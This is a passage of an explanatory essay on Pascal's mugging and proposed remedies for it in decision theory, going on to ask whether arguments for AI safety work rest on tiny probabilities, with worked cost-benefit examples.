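A second remedy limits how good an outcome can be. For example, the value of saving n lives could be

V(n) = n / (1 + n/10^12)

Saving 1,000 lives is then worth almost exactly 1,000 units, but no number of lives is worth more than a trillion. The stranger's offer is worth less than 10^−20 × 10^12 units, or a hundred-millionth of a life, and a bigger promise barely changes that.

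Someone with a very high ceiling would still pay, as the philosopher Petra Kosonen points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), so the ceiling must be low enough to prevent this. With a ceiling of 10^25, for example, the offer is worth about 100,000 lives.

Caution about risk does not always remove the need for a ceiling. In a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a cautious person gives good but unlikely outcomes less weight than their probability. If the weight is the square of the probability, 10^−20 becomes 10^−40, and the stranger can offset this by promising 10^60 lives.

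Beckstead and Thomas describe several costs of this kind of timidity. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life is already very close to the ceiling, and someone chooses between two bets on a fair coin:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | One hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | One hour and one second of misery |

The extra years in B add almost no value, so one second of misery can make A the better bet. The probabilities here are ordinary, so the ceiling on value doesn't only affect gambles with tiny probabilities.

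A ceiling on value can also favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence of an equally happy past but can't quite rule out that someone falsified the records. Suppose that a benefit to one person is normally worth 1 unit, but that if the past was happy, the world is so near the ceiling that the benefit is worth only a trillionth of that. Helping all 10 billion people alive is then worth 0.01 units. Suppose another policy helps 1,000 people, at full value, only if the records are false. If the probability of that is 1 in 10,000, the policy has an expected value of 0.1 units. The timid choice is therefore the second policy, although it will almost certainly help no one.

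A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept, because further years of misery seem to matter no less when there have already been many. Kosonen adds that, near such a limit, a chance of one extra lollipop could outweigh an equal chance of a vast number of unhappy lives.

Defenders of a limit on utility can reply that it follows from standard axioms of expected utility, which makes it the orthodox position in decision theory. Russell notes that they can also separate utility from value and limit only utility. Lives then keep their full value, but a person eventually stops being willing to gamble for more of them. This makes the limit easier to accept, but the person still makes the same choices between A and B.

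### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, a cousin of Daniel, proposed in the early eighteenth century that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that they ought to, while Nicholas Smith argues only that they may. Kosonen reports thresholds that differ by a factor of more than 100 billion:

| Proposed by | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
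| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day |
| The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the chances that men aged 47 and 37 die within a day |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row |

Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold, within reason.

The simplest version of the rule drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold. This makes it partition dependent, meaning that its results depend on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million and a disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the analyst divides the disaster into 10,000 equally likely variants, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so the rule drops them all.

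One fix is to count outcomes as different only if the person prefers one to another. That helps if all 10,000 variants are equally bad, but not if each is slightly worse than the last. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better fix, which they call tail discounting. The person ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores the most extreme one-in-a-million share of probability at each end, except to break ties. This removes only a thousandth of the disaster's probability, however finely the analyst divides the disaster into variants.

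Tail discounting makes decisions extremely sensitive to small differences in probability near the threshold. A chance just below the threshold of saving 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of saving one life. Just above the threshold, tail discounting also favors long shots as strongly as ordinary expected value does. If the threshold is one in a million and value has no ceiling, any sure payoff is worse than a 1.1-in-a-million chance of a large enough prize.

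Kosonen shows that people who use this rule may also pay for something they could have had for free. Her example works with several versions of discounting. In the version below, the person ignores any loss with a total probability below 2%.

1. The person holds a ticket with a 98% chance of paying $1. Otherwise, a coin toss decides whether they win $1 or lose $1 million, but they may cancel the toss before it happens.
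2. If they never cancel, they have a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. They ignore the loss and value the ticket at 99 cents.
3. If they always cancel, they have a 98% chance of $1 and otherwise get nothing. This is worth 98 cents.
4. They know that if the toss came up, they would cancel it, because a 50% chance of losing $1 million is far too large to ignore.
5. They therefore pay half a cent now to give up the right to cancel. They could have had the same gamble free by deciding not to use that right.

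A defender may say that the person should make a plan and stick to it. Kosonen replies that the plan requires them to face a 50% chance of losing $1 million, for a chance of gaining $1, when they could walk away without losing anything. This reply is strong because the loss could be as large as we like. The problem arises because mixing gambles can push a serious risk below the threshold without making it less serious once the person faces it.

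Small chances also add up across people. In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for the Earth and many operators each control a defence system with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are 10 million systems, each with an independent 1 in 2 million chance. Together they have a 99.3% chance of success, but if every operator ignores chances below one in a million, nobody fires. The operators could instead apply the threshold to the group's combined chance. Each operator's decision then depends on how many others face the same choice, even if those others are far away and their chances are independent.

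### A penalty for leverage

In 2007, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to doubt the mugger more as the promise gets larger. If one person controls the fate of N others, someone who does not know which of the N + 1 people they are should assign a probability of 1/(N + 1) to being the one in control. This is called a leverage penalty.

Let q be the prior probability that such a situation exists at all. The expected number of lives that depend on you is then

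q × 1/(N + 1) × N

This is always less than q, so promising more lives doesn't help the mugger. A later version of *Exceeding Expectations* calls it implausible that credence must fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows. Hanson's suggestion at least gives a reason for credence to fall that fast.

The penalty applies the principle of indifference to whose position one occupies, so its size depends on how the possibilities are divided. In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger promises Pascal himself a thousand quadrillion happy days. Splitting probability evenly over the people affected gives no penalty, since Pascal is the only one. Splitting it evenly over days of life gives a penalty of about 1 in 10^18, because Pascal would make the decision on only one of those days. Splitting it only over people whom a stranger has asked for money may also give hardly any penalty.

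Yudkowsky worried that the penalty would make people reject strong evidence, as in his case of the silhouette in the sky. How serious this is depends on the number of lives promised. Overcoming a penalty of 1 in 10^40 takes a Bayes factor of 10^40, which a stranger could provide by correctly predicting 133 tosses of a fair coin, if trickery were impossible. For a googolplex of lives, the stranger would have to predict a number of tosses with about 100 digits.

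The penalty's second weakness is that it works against muggers who offer only words, but a little evidence brings the original problem back. Suppose q is one in a million and the stranger, who has promised to save 10^40 lives, correctly predicts 30 coin tosses, which multiplies the odds by about a billion. The probability that the promise is true rises only from 10^−46 to 10^−37, but the expected number of lives saved rises from a millionth to about 1,000. Paying $5 then has the higher expected value, although the stranger is almost certainly lying.

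### Shrinking large estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should combine an unreliable estimate of a project's expected value with a prior about how much good similar projects usually do, rather than take the estimate literally. If both the prior and the estimate's error follow bell curves, Bayes's rule gives a weighted average of the estimate and the prior's mean, with more weight on the more precise one.

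Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. Someone then estimates a project's value at X, with an error that is also X because bolder claims are harder to check. The adjusted estimate is

(X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (1 + X²)

| Original estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

Above 1, a larger estimate counts for less. But if the error stays small, a large estimate still counts for a lot. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1, for example, becomes 500.

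The result depends heavily on using a bell curve as the prior. The bell curve gives values above 10 a probability of less than 1 in 10^23, which practically rules out enormous payoffs before anyone looks at the project. A Cauchy distribution, which has a similar shape but much heavier tails, gives those values a probability of about 3%. With that prior, an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.95, and so does an estimate of a million with an error of a million. Larger claims then count for as much as smaller ones, instead of less.

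Karnofsky can reply that a prior should reflect experience, and few charitable projects turn out to be ten times better than the others. That experience is a good guide for comparing ordinary charities. But it is much weaker evidence of how often a project might affect 10^40 people, and that part of the prior determines how much pull tiny probabilities have.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

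Tarsney proposes replacing expected value with stochastic dominance, the principle behind the argument about a distant galaxy. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Under this rule, a person may choose any option that no other option dominates.

On its own, this rule permits far too much. It would let someone choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney answers that people who care about the total value of the world don't know how much value it already contains, and this background uncertainty makes the rule much stricter.

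Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. It lifts the total above a given level if it succeeds and the background total (the total without the gamble) was up to two lives short. It drops the total below that level if it fails and the background total was less than one life above. If the probabilities of different background totals are spread out smoothly enough, the first case is nearly twice as likely as the second. The gamble therefore raises the chance of reaching any given level, so it dominates doing nothing.

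The later version of *Exceeding Expectations* calculates how closely this matches expected value. The background is a bell-like distribution with a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre, and each gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death:

| Possible gain | Chance needed for a higher expected value | Chance needed to dominate doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | 25% | 25.2% |
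| 2,000 lives | 0.025% | 0.30% |

The two rules almost agree about the ordinary gamble, but the long shot needs a probability 12 times higher under dominance. When the alternative is a sure gain, a long shot below a certain probability cannot be dominant, however large its payoff. That minimum probability is roughly the sure gain divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. If the sure gain is ten lives and the width is a billion lives, the minimum is about 1 in 100 million. With the same width, if $5 is worth a thousandth of a life, the minimum for the stranger's offer is about 10^−12, so a person with a credence of 10^−20 may refuse it.

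But the minimum falls as the background uncertainty grows. If the middle half of the distribution were 10^25 lives wide, the minimum would be about 10^−28, and a person would have to pay the stranger. Uncertainty that wide is a real possibility, because *Exceeding Expectations* itself argues that nobody knows an upper limit to the size of the universe or the number of beings in it. The background uncertainty works much as the distant galaxy did in the argument for recklessness.

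Tarsney accepts this consequence. If a long shot is stochastically dominant, he thinks there is a much better argument for taking it than expected value provided. His position is consistent, since stochastic dominance is harder to reject than an intuition about long shots. But his rule therefore protects people from the mugger only if they are not too uncertain about the universe.

### Treating decision theory as a tool

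In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) suggests that people should stop using formal decision theory when it gives absurd results. He considers a button that will almost certainly destroy everything in the observable universe, which is assumed to be worth 10^100 units. Someone maximising expected value would press the button if it had a 1 in 10^20 chance of creating more than 10^120 units. Schwitzgebel thinks a person can reasonably ignore this calculation. Physicists likewise use quantum mechanics and general relativity where each works, although nobody has reconciled the two theories.

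He deliberately gives no threshold. He says expected value stops being a useful model below some vague level of probability, or when payoffs are infinite. He adds that infinite payoffs may be the normal case, because standard physics suggests that almost every action has infinitely many good and bad consequences.

Another philosopher, Richard Chappell, objected that reasoning informally does not avoid the trilemma, because anyone disposed to act in some way in every possible case will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not they write the rule down. Schwitzgebel replied that he need not decide in advance what to do about the devil's tickets. If the devil appeared, Schwitzgebel said, he would have to rethink so much about the world, including whether a person could remain the same person for 10^500 years, that he can't predict what would be reasonable.

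This is a fair reason for an individual not to adopt a complete theory, but it is less helpful to a government or foundation that must explain its choices beforehand. Without an account of when expected value reasoning fails, officials could follow it only when they like the result.

### Two long shots compared

All these approaches can justify keeping the $5, but they give different answers in less extreme cases. Suppose someone can either save ten lives for certain or take a 1 in 10 million chance of saving 10 billion, which has an expected value of 1,000 lives. The table uses the ceiling of a trillion, the threshold of one in a million and the background width of a billion lives from the examples above. It assumes that the 1 in 10 million probability already reflects all the evidence.

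| Approach | The stranger's $5 offer | The chance to save 10 billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain expected value | Must pay | Must take the chance |
| Cancellation | Must refuse, if the split is exactly even | Must take the chance, unless an equal loss is as likely |
| Ceiling on value | Must refuse | Must take the chance |
| Ignoring small probabilities (Monton's view) | Must refuse | Must save the ten |
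| Leverage penalty | Must refuse without further evidence | Must take the chance |
| Karnofsky's adjustment | Must refuse, with a bell-curve prior | Depends on the reliability of the estimate |
| Stochastic dominance | May pay or refuse | Must take the chance |
| Schwitzgebel's view | May refuse | Left to judgment |

Several verdicts in the last column depend on numbers that nobody knows how to set. With a ceiling of 10 million lives instead of a trillion, the 1 in 10 million chance is worth less than one life, so the person must save the ten. With Monton's own threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, they must take the chance. If the middle half of the background distribution is only a million lives wide, stochastic dominance permits either choice.

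## Whether work on AI risk depends on a tiny probability

Some critics call AI safety work a Pascal's mugging. Supporters often reply that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not tiny, since many forecasters put it at several per cent or more. The two sides often mean different probabilities.

### Three probabilities

As an illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that 10,000 people working on safety together lower it to 9%. Three probabilities describe this situation:

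- The probability of catastrophe without their work is 10%.
- The probability that the whole field's effort prevents a catastrophe is 1%.
- The probability that one person makes the difference is one in a million, on average.

With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance that work on AI risk prevents extinction is worth 8,000 expected lives, ignoring future generations. If the chance were a billion times smaller, but survival would also allow 10^40 people to live in the future, the work would be worth about 10^25 expected lives.

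| | Field cuts the risk by one percentage point | Field cuts it by a billionth of that |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe without the field | 10% | 10% |
| Probability that the field prevents it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 billion |
| Probability that one person does | 1 in a million | 1 in a quadrillion |
| Expected present lives saved per person | 8,000 | 0.000008 |
| Expected future lives per person | 10^34 | 10^25 |

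In the second column, the work is almost worthless to people alive today and looks important only because of the future population. The probability of catastrophe is the same in both columns, so we can't tell from it which column describes AI safety work.

The next recruit may also add more or less than the average share. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates that if 350 people work in the field and returns diminish, one more career cuts existential risk by 49 in a million. Under the same model, a recruit who joined 10,000 others would cut it by less than two in a million. Both figures depend on the assumption that a large enough workforce would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and they are not evidence for it.

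### Why a high risk does not settle the matter

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the usual reply to critics, which is that the estimated risk is not tiny. Its author asked people in AI safety how likely human extinction was within a decade and heard answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, but never one in a sextillion. The author's guess was about 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this reply uses the wrong probability. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a "bajillion", but the stranger says the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. He also says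 this can't be a Pascal's mugging because the probability of hell is 50%, yet the chance that giving him your wallet would change the outcome is still tiny.

Nobody should find that persuasive. The 50% is the chance of hell if you keep your wallet, but your decision depends on the chance that handing it over changes the result. The same would be true if an asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth and the stranger promised to deflect it in exchange for your wallet.

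Thornley nevertheless rejects the charge against AI safety, because he thinks one person's chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough. He argues that the outcome is still open and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. However, knowing someone who knows a president gives a person little influence over the president. If each of four steps had a 1% chance of working, and the last step averted the catastrophe, the whole chain would succeed one time in 100 million. That chance would still save an expected 80 lives among people now living, so his conclusion can hold even if one person's chance is small, as long as there is some reason to believe in each step.

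One reader objected that people usually mention the high risk when discussing what governments should do. The argument then only has to add that a government could do something about a high risk, which few people would deny. It is much more doubtful that an individual could, so someone choosing a career needs a separate argument that their work could help.

### Small shares of a large effort

Yudkowsky came to regret coining the term "Pascal's mugging" because people applied it to any charitable appeal with high stakes. He accepts that an extra dollar spent on AI safety raises the probability of success by only a tiny amount, but says this is true of any large effort that either succeeds or fails. He would call the reasoning Pascalian only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to shut down further discussion. He also argues that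 in a world with several serious dangers, anyone whose project has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate should be able to find a better project.

The field's chance matters because it can differ greatly between two people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of averting catastrophe. Suppose one is among 10,000 researchers who together cut the risk by a percentage point. The other has a theory with a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and could apply it alone. If 10,000 people adopted the theory, their combined chance would still be one in a million. Their work has the same expected value, but only the theorist's is Pascalian by Yudkowsky's standard. If all the researchers dismissed their own chances as negligible, they would give up a 1% chance of saving everyone, much like the operators of the asteroid defences.

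Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, sets out what a person working on AI safety might believe:

1. There is a 10% chance that humanity will create superintelligence within 100 years.
2. There is a 30% chance that more and earlier work can solve the safety problem.
3. A team of five, working for their whole careers, would achieve 1% of that, or 0.3 percentage points.
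4. The team therefore has a 0.03% chance of making the difference, and each member's share is 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000.

Wiblin's figures are only an example, and both the field and AI have changed since 2015. Five more people would have increased the total effort by a fifth then, but would increase it by only 0.05% in a field of 10,000. However, superintelligence within a century now looks far more likely than 10%.

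Gregory Lewis, who also works on existential risk, compares such chances with the risks that societies routinely guard against. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million has an engine failure that leads to a fatal crash. Pilots still rehearse engine failures, and people don't regard this as a case of Pascal's mugging. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to threaten humanity, although the chance of such an impact is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. Lewis concludes that a chance of at least one in a million should not raise Pascalian worries, and leaves open whether a chance of 10^−60 should.

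He also notes that the size of a risk depends on how we divide up the activity. He roughly estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries an 8 in a million chance of injury, so someone who did this every day for 70 years would have about an 18% chance. A rule of ignoring small chances would therefore permit each crossing but forbid the daily habit. Likewise, a career in AI safety can be counted as one choice with a one-in-a-million chance of success, or as thousands of working days that each have a far smaller chance.

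Across millions of flights, good aviation training almost certainly prevents some crashes, whereas 10,000 AI safety researchers may all be working to prevent a single event that would not have happened anyway. Voting is a closer analogy to AI safety, because many people contribute to one result. In an election with n voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly 1/n to 10/n, depending on how close the race is. Suppose there are 10 million voters, the chance is 1 in 10 million, and a better government would be worth $500 to each of 20 million residents. The expected benefit of a vote is then $1,000. In a country twice the size, the chance would halve and the total benefit would double, so a vote would still be worth $1,000.

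Voters have better evidence for their probability estimates, though. Polls and past results show how often elections are close, while no record shows how often safety research prevents catastrophes. Participants in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* add that a vote can influence policy by changing the margin, even if it does not decide the result. They also point out that cancer researchers produce measurable advances every year, while safety researchers may never know whether they helped.

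### The price of a pint

Some arguments for reducing existential risk do resemble Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a mugger who approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and says that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will wipe out humanity. According to the mugger, the brewery that makes the descendant's beer also runs the only laboratory close to a vaccine, but it needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so the descendant must buy the mugger a pint.

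Pascal assigns a probability of one in a billion to the plot being real and, if it is, one in a million to the story about the brewery, so the joint probability is one in a quadrillion. But the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, which makes ten quadrillion lives of a hundred years each. Buying the pint would therefore save ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance that something else will destroy humanity before then. That lowers the expected benefit to a tenth of a life, which is still very good value for £2.

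Unlike Bostrom's mugger, this one takes the payoff from published research on humanity's future, so Pascal can't dismiss it as made up. He could instead count only the lives of people alive today. At a probability of one in a quadrillion, the pint saves an expected 0.000008 lives, or one life per £250,000, whereas bed nets save a life for about $5,000.

After Pascal pays, the mugger warns that tiny chances of affecting humanity's future will now bear on everything he does all day. Driving to one supermarket might cause a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Shopping at another might support a chain whose bright orange packaging makes future leaders more aggressive. Pascal hopes that these possibilities balance, but the mugger raises the problem of cluelessness again by answering that not knowing which risk is larger does not make them equal.

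Real advocates have used similar arithmetic. Wiblin wrote that most people who work on AI risk think their chances are far from infinitesimal, but readers responded with Bostrom's argument, as reported in a New Yorker profile. Bostrom calculated that if there is a 1% chance of a future with trillions of digital minds, lowering existential risk by only 10^−18 percentage points would do 100 billion times as much good as saving a billion people today.

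*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that such calculations make reducing risk look many orders of magnitude more valuable than it is. In another of Bostrom's examples, 10^16 people will live on Earth over the next billion years if humanity survives, so lowering the risk of extinction by 10^−8 saves 100 million expected lives. This assumes that lowering the risk secures the whole billion years. Thorstad replies that people today can mainly affect the risk in their own and nearby centuries, and that later dangers would remain.

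Suppose each century holds a billion lives and carries a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity then survives four more centuries on average, and lowering this century's risk by 10^−8 saves about 50 expected lives. To get an astronomical number instead, an advocate has to argue that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* wrote that when critics of longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a top priority) mention a tiny probability, they may mean the probability that the future contains septillions of people. In that case, a high estimate of AI risk can strengthen their objection, because a higher chance of extinction soon makes that future less likely.

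### Counting only people alive today

An argument that leaves out future generations avoids this dispute. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's usual cost-benefit method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

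1. The package costs less than $400 billion over a decade and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life saved is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
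4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

The package passes the test, but it would fail if it lowered the risk by only 0.01 points, because the benefit to living Americans would then be about $52 billion, far below the cost. In a Pascalian argument, by contrast, the payoff is so large that dividing the probability by ten makes no practical difference. The weak point of the calculation is the estimate that the package lowers the risk by 0.1 points, which is the authors' judgment. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, so we can't conclude much from the calculation about that part alone.

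*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. The amount people are usually willing to pay for safety implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified even if the model gives no value to future generations.

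Shulman and Thornley warn that the argument from future generations demands more than voters in a democracy would accept. If extinction would be an overwhelming loss, a government should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. For example, it might cut medical care and pensions to build underground colonies.

*Paper summary*, a digest of the case for longtermism by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, considers an intermediate case, in which spending $1 billion on AI alignment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the spending saves 80,000 present lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. A government that values a life at $7 million should consider this well worth the money. A donor who can save a life for $5,000 by funding bed nets should prefer to do that, unless the benefits to future generations make up the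 difference. Greaves and MacAskill consider the charge of fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to their view, and reply partly that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences.

### Harmful effects and unreliable numbers

Safety work can also make a catastrophe more likely. A reader of Thornley's post commented that most people in the field seem to think some respected projects increase the risk, but disagree about which ones. If a researcher has a three-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and a two-in-a-million chance of causing one, the work saves 8,000 lives in expectation, as in the first example. If the chance of causing one is four in a million, the work loses 8,000 lives in expectation. Thornley's story avoids this complication by assuming that the stranger in the alley either helps or does nothing.

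Small probabilities are also hard to estimate. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people can learn to reason about chances of 1 in 10,000 but only confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. Choosing the most promising project makes the errors worse, an effect called the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten projects would each save ten lives, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The project with the highest estimate will almost certainly be one estimated to save 100 lives.

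Large probabilities can also be misreported. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) attributed a 0.75% estimate of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose actual estimate was 25%, about 33 times as high. A member of the group pointed out the error nearly six weeks later, and Hazem suspected that other figures in the calculation were wrong too.

*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) asks for more than a large expected value before anyone acts on an unusual danger. People should first have a trustworthy lower limit on its probability and search for other hypotheses with equal or greater expected losses. *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, which compares predictions of AI doom to Pascal's mugging, likewise notes that people who pay every con artist posing as an alien will have nothing left for a real alien.

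A reader of Lewis's essay proposed that a tiny probability is Pascalian only if it lacks solid evidence. If astronomers could show that a telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, we could take that number at face value. The one in a million in the first example has weaker support, but it was calculated by dividing a guess about the field, one percentage point, by 10,000. That makes it about as reliable as the guess about the field, and different from a direct guess about a one-in-a-million event.

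### Which arguments are Pascalian

One test is to leave future generations out of the calculation. Suppose a career in AI safety costs $200,000 a year for 40 years, or $8 million. Spending the same money on bed nets would save 1,600 lives. The career does more good for people alive today than the bed nets if its net chance of preventing extinction is above 1 in 5 million.

| Argument | Pascalian? |
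|---|---|
| Governments should pay for measures that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, for the sake of people alive today | No |
| A person should join a field that can cut the risk by a percentage point, because an average share is worth 8,000 present lives | No |
| A person should join a field that almost certainly cannot affect the outcome, because the stakes are so high | Yes |
| Any reduction in risk, however small, outweighs all present needs because the future could hold 10^40 people | Yes |
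| AI safety is worth funding for people alive today, and future generations make it more important still | Only if the second part is needed to justify the cost and depends on a tiny probability |

The arguments in the first two rows can still be wrong. A critic who thinks the field has no effect, or does harm, should dispute the percentage point directly. Calling the work a Pascal's mugging is fair only if its supporters would reach the same conclusion with a number a billion times smaller.
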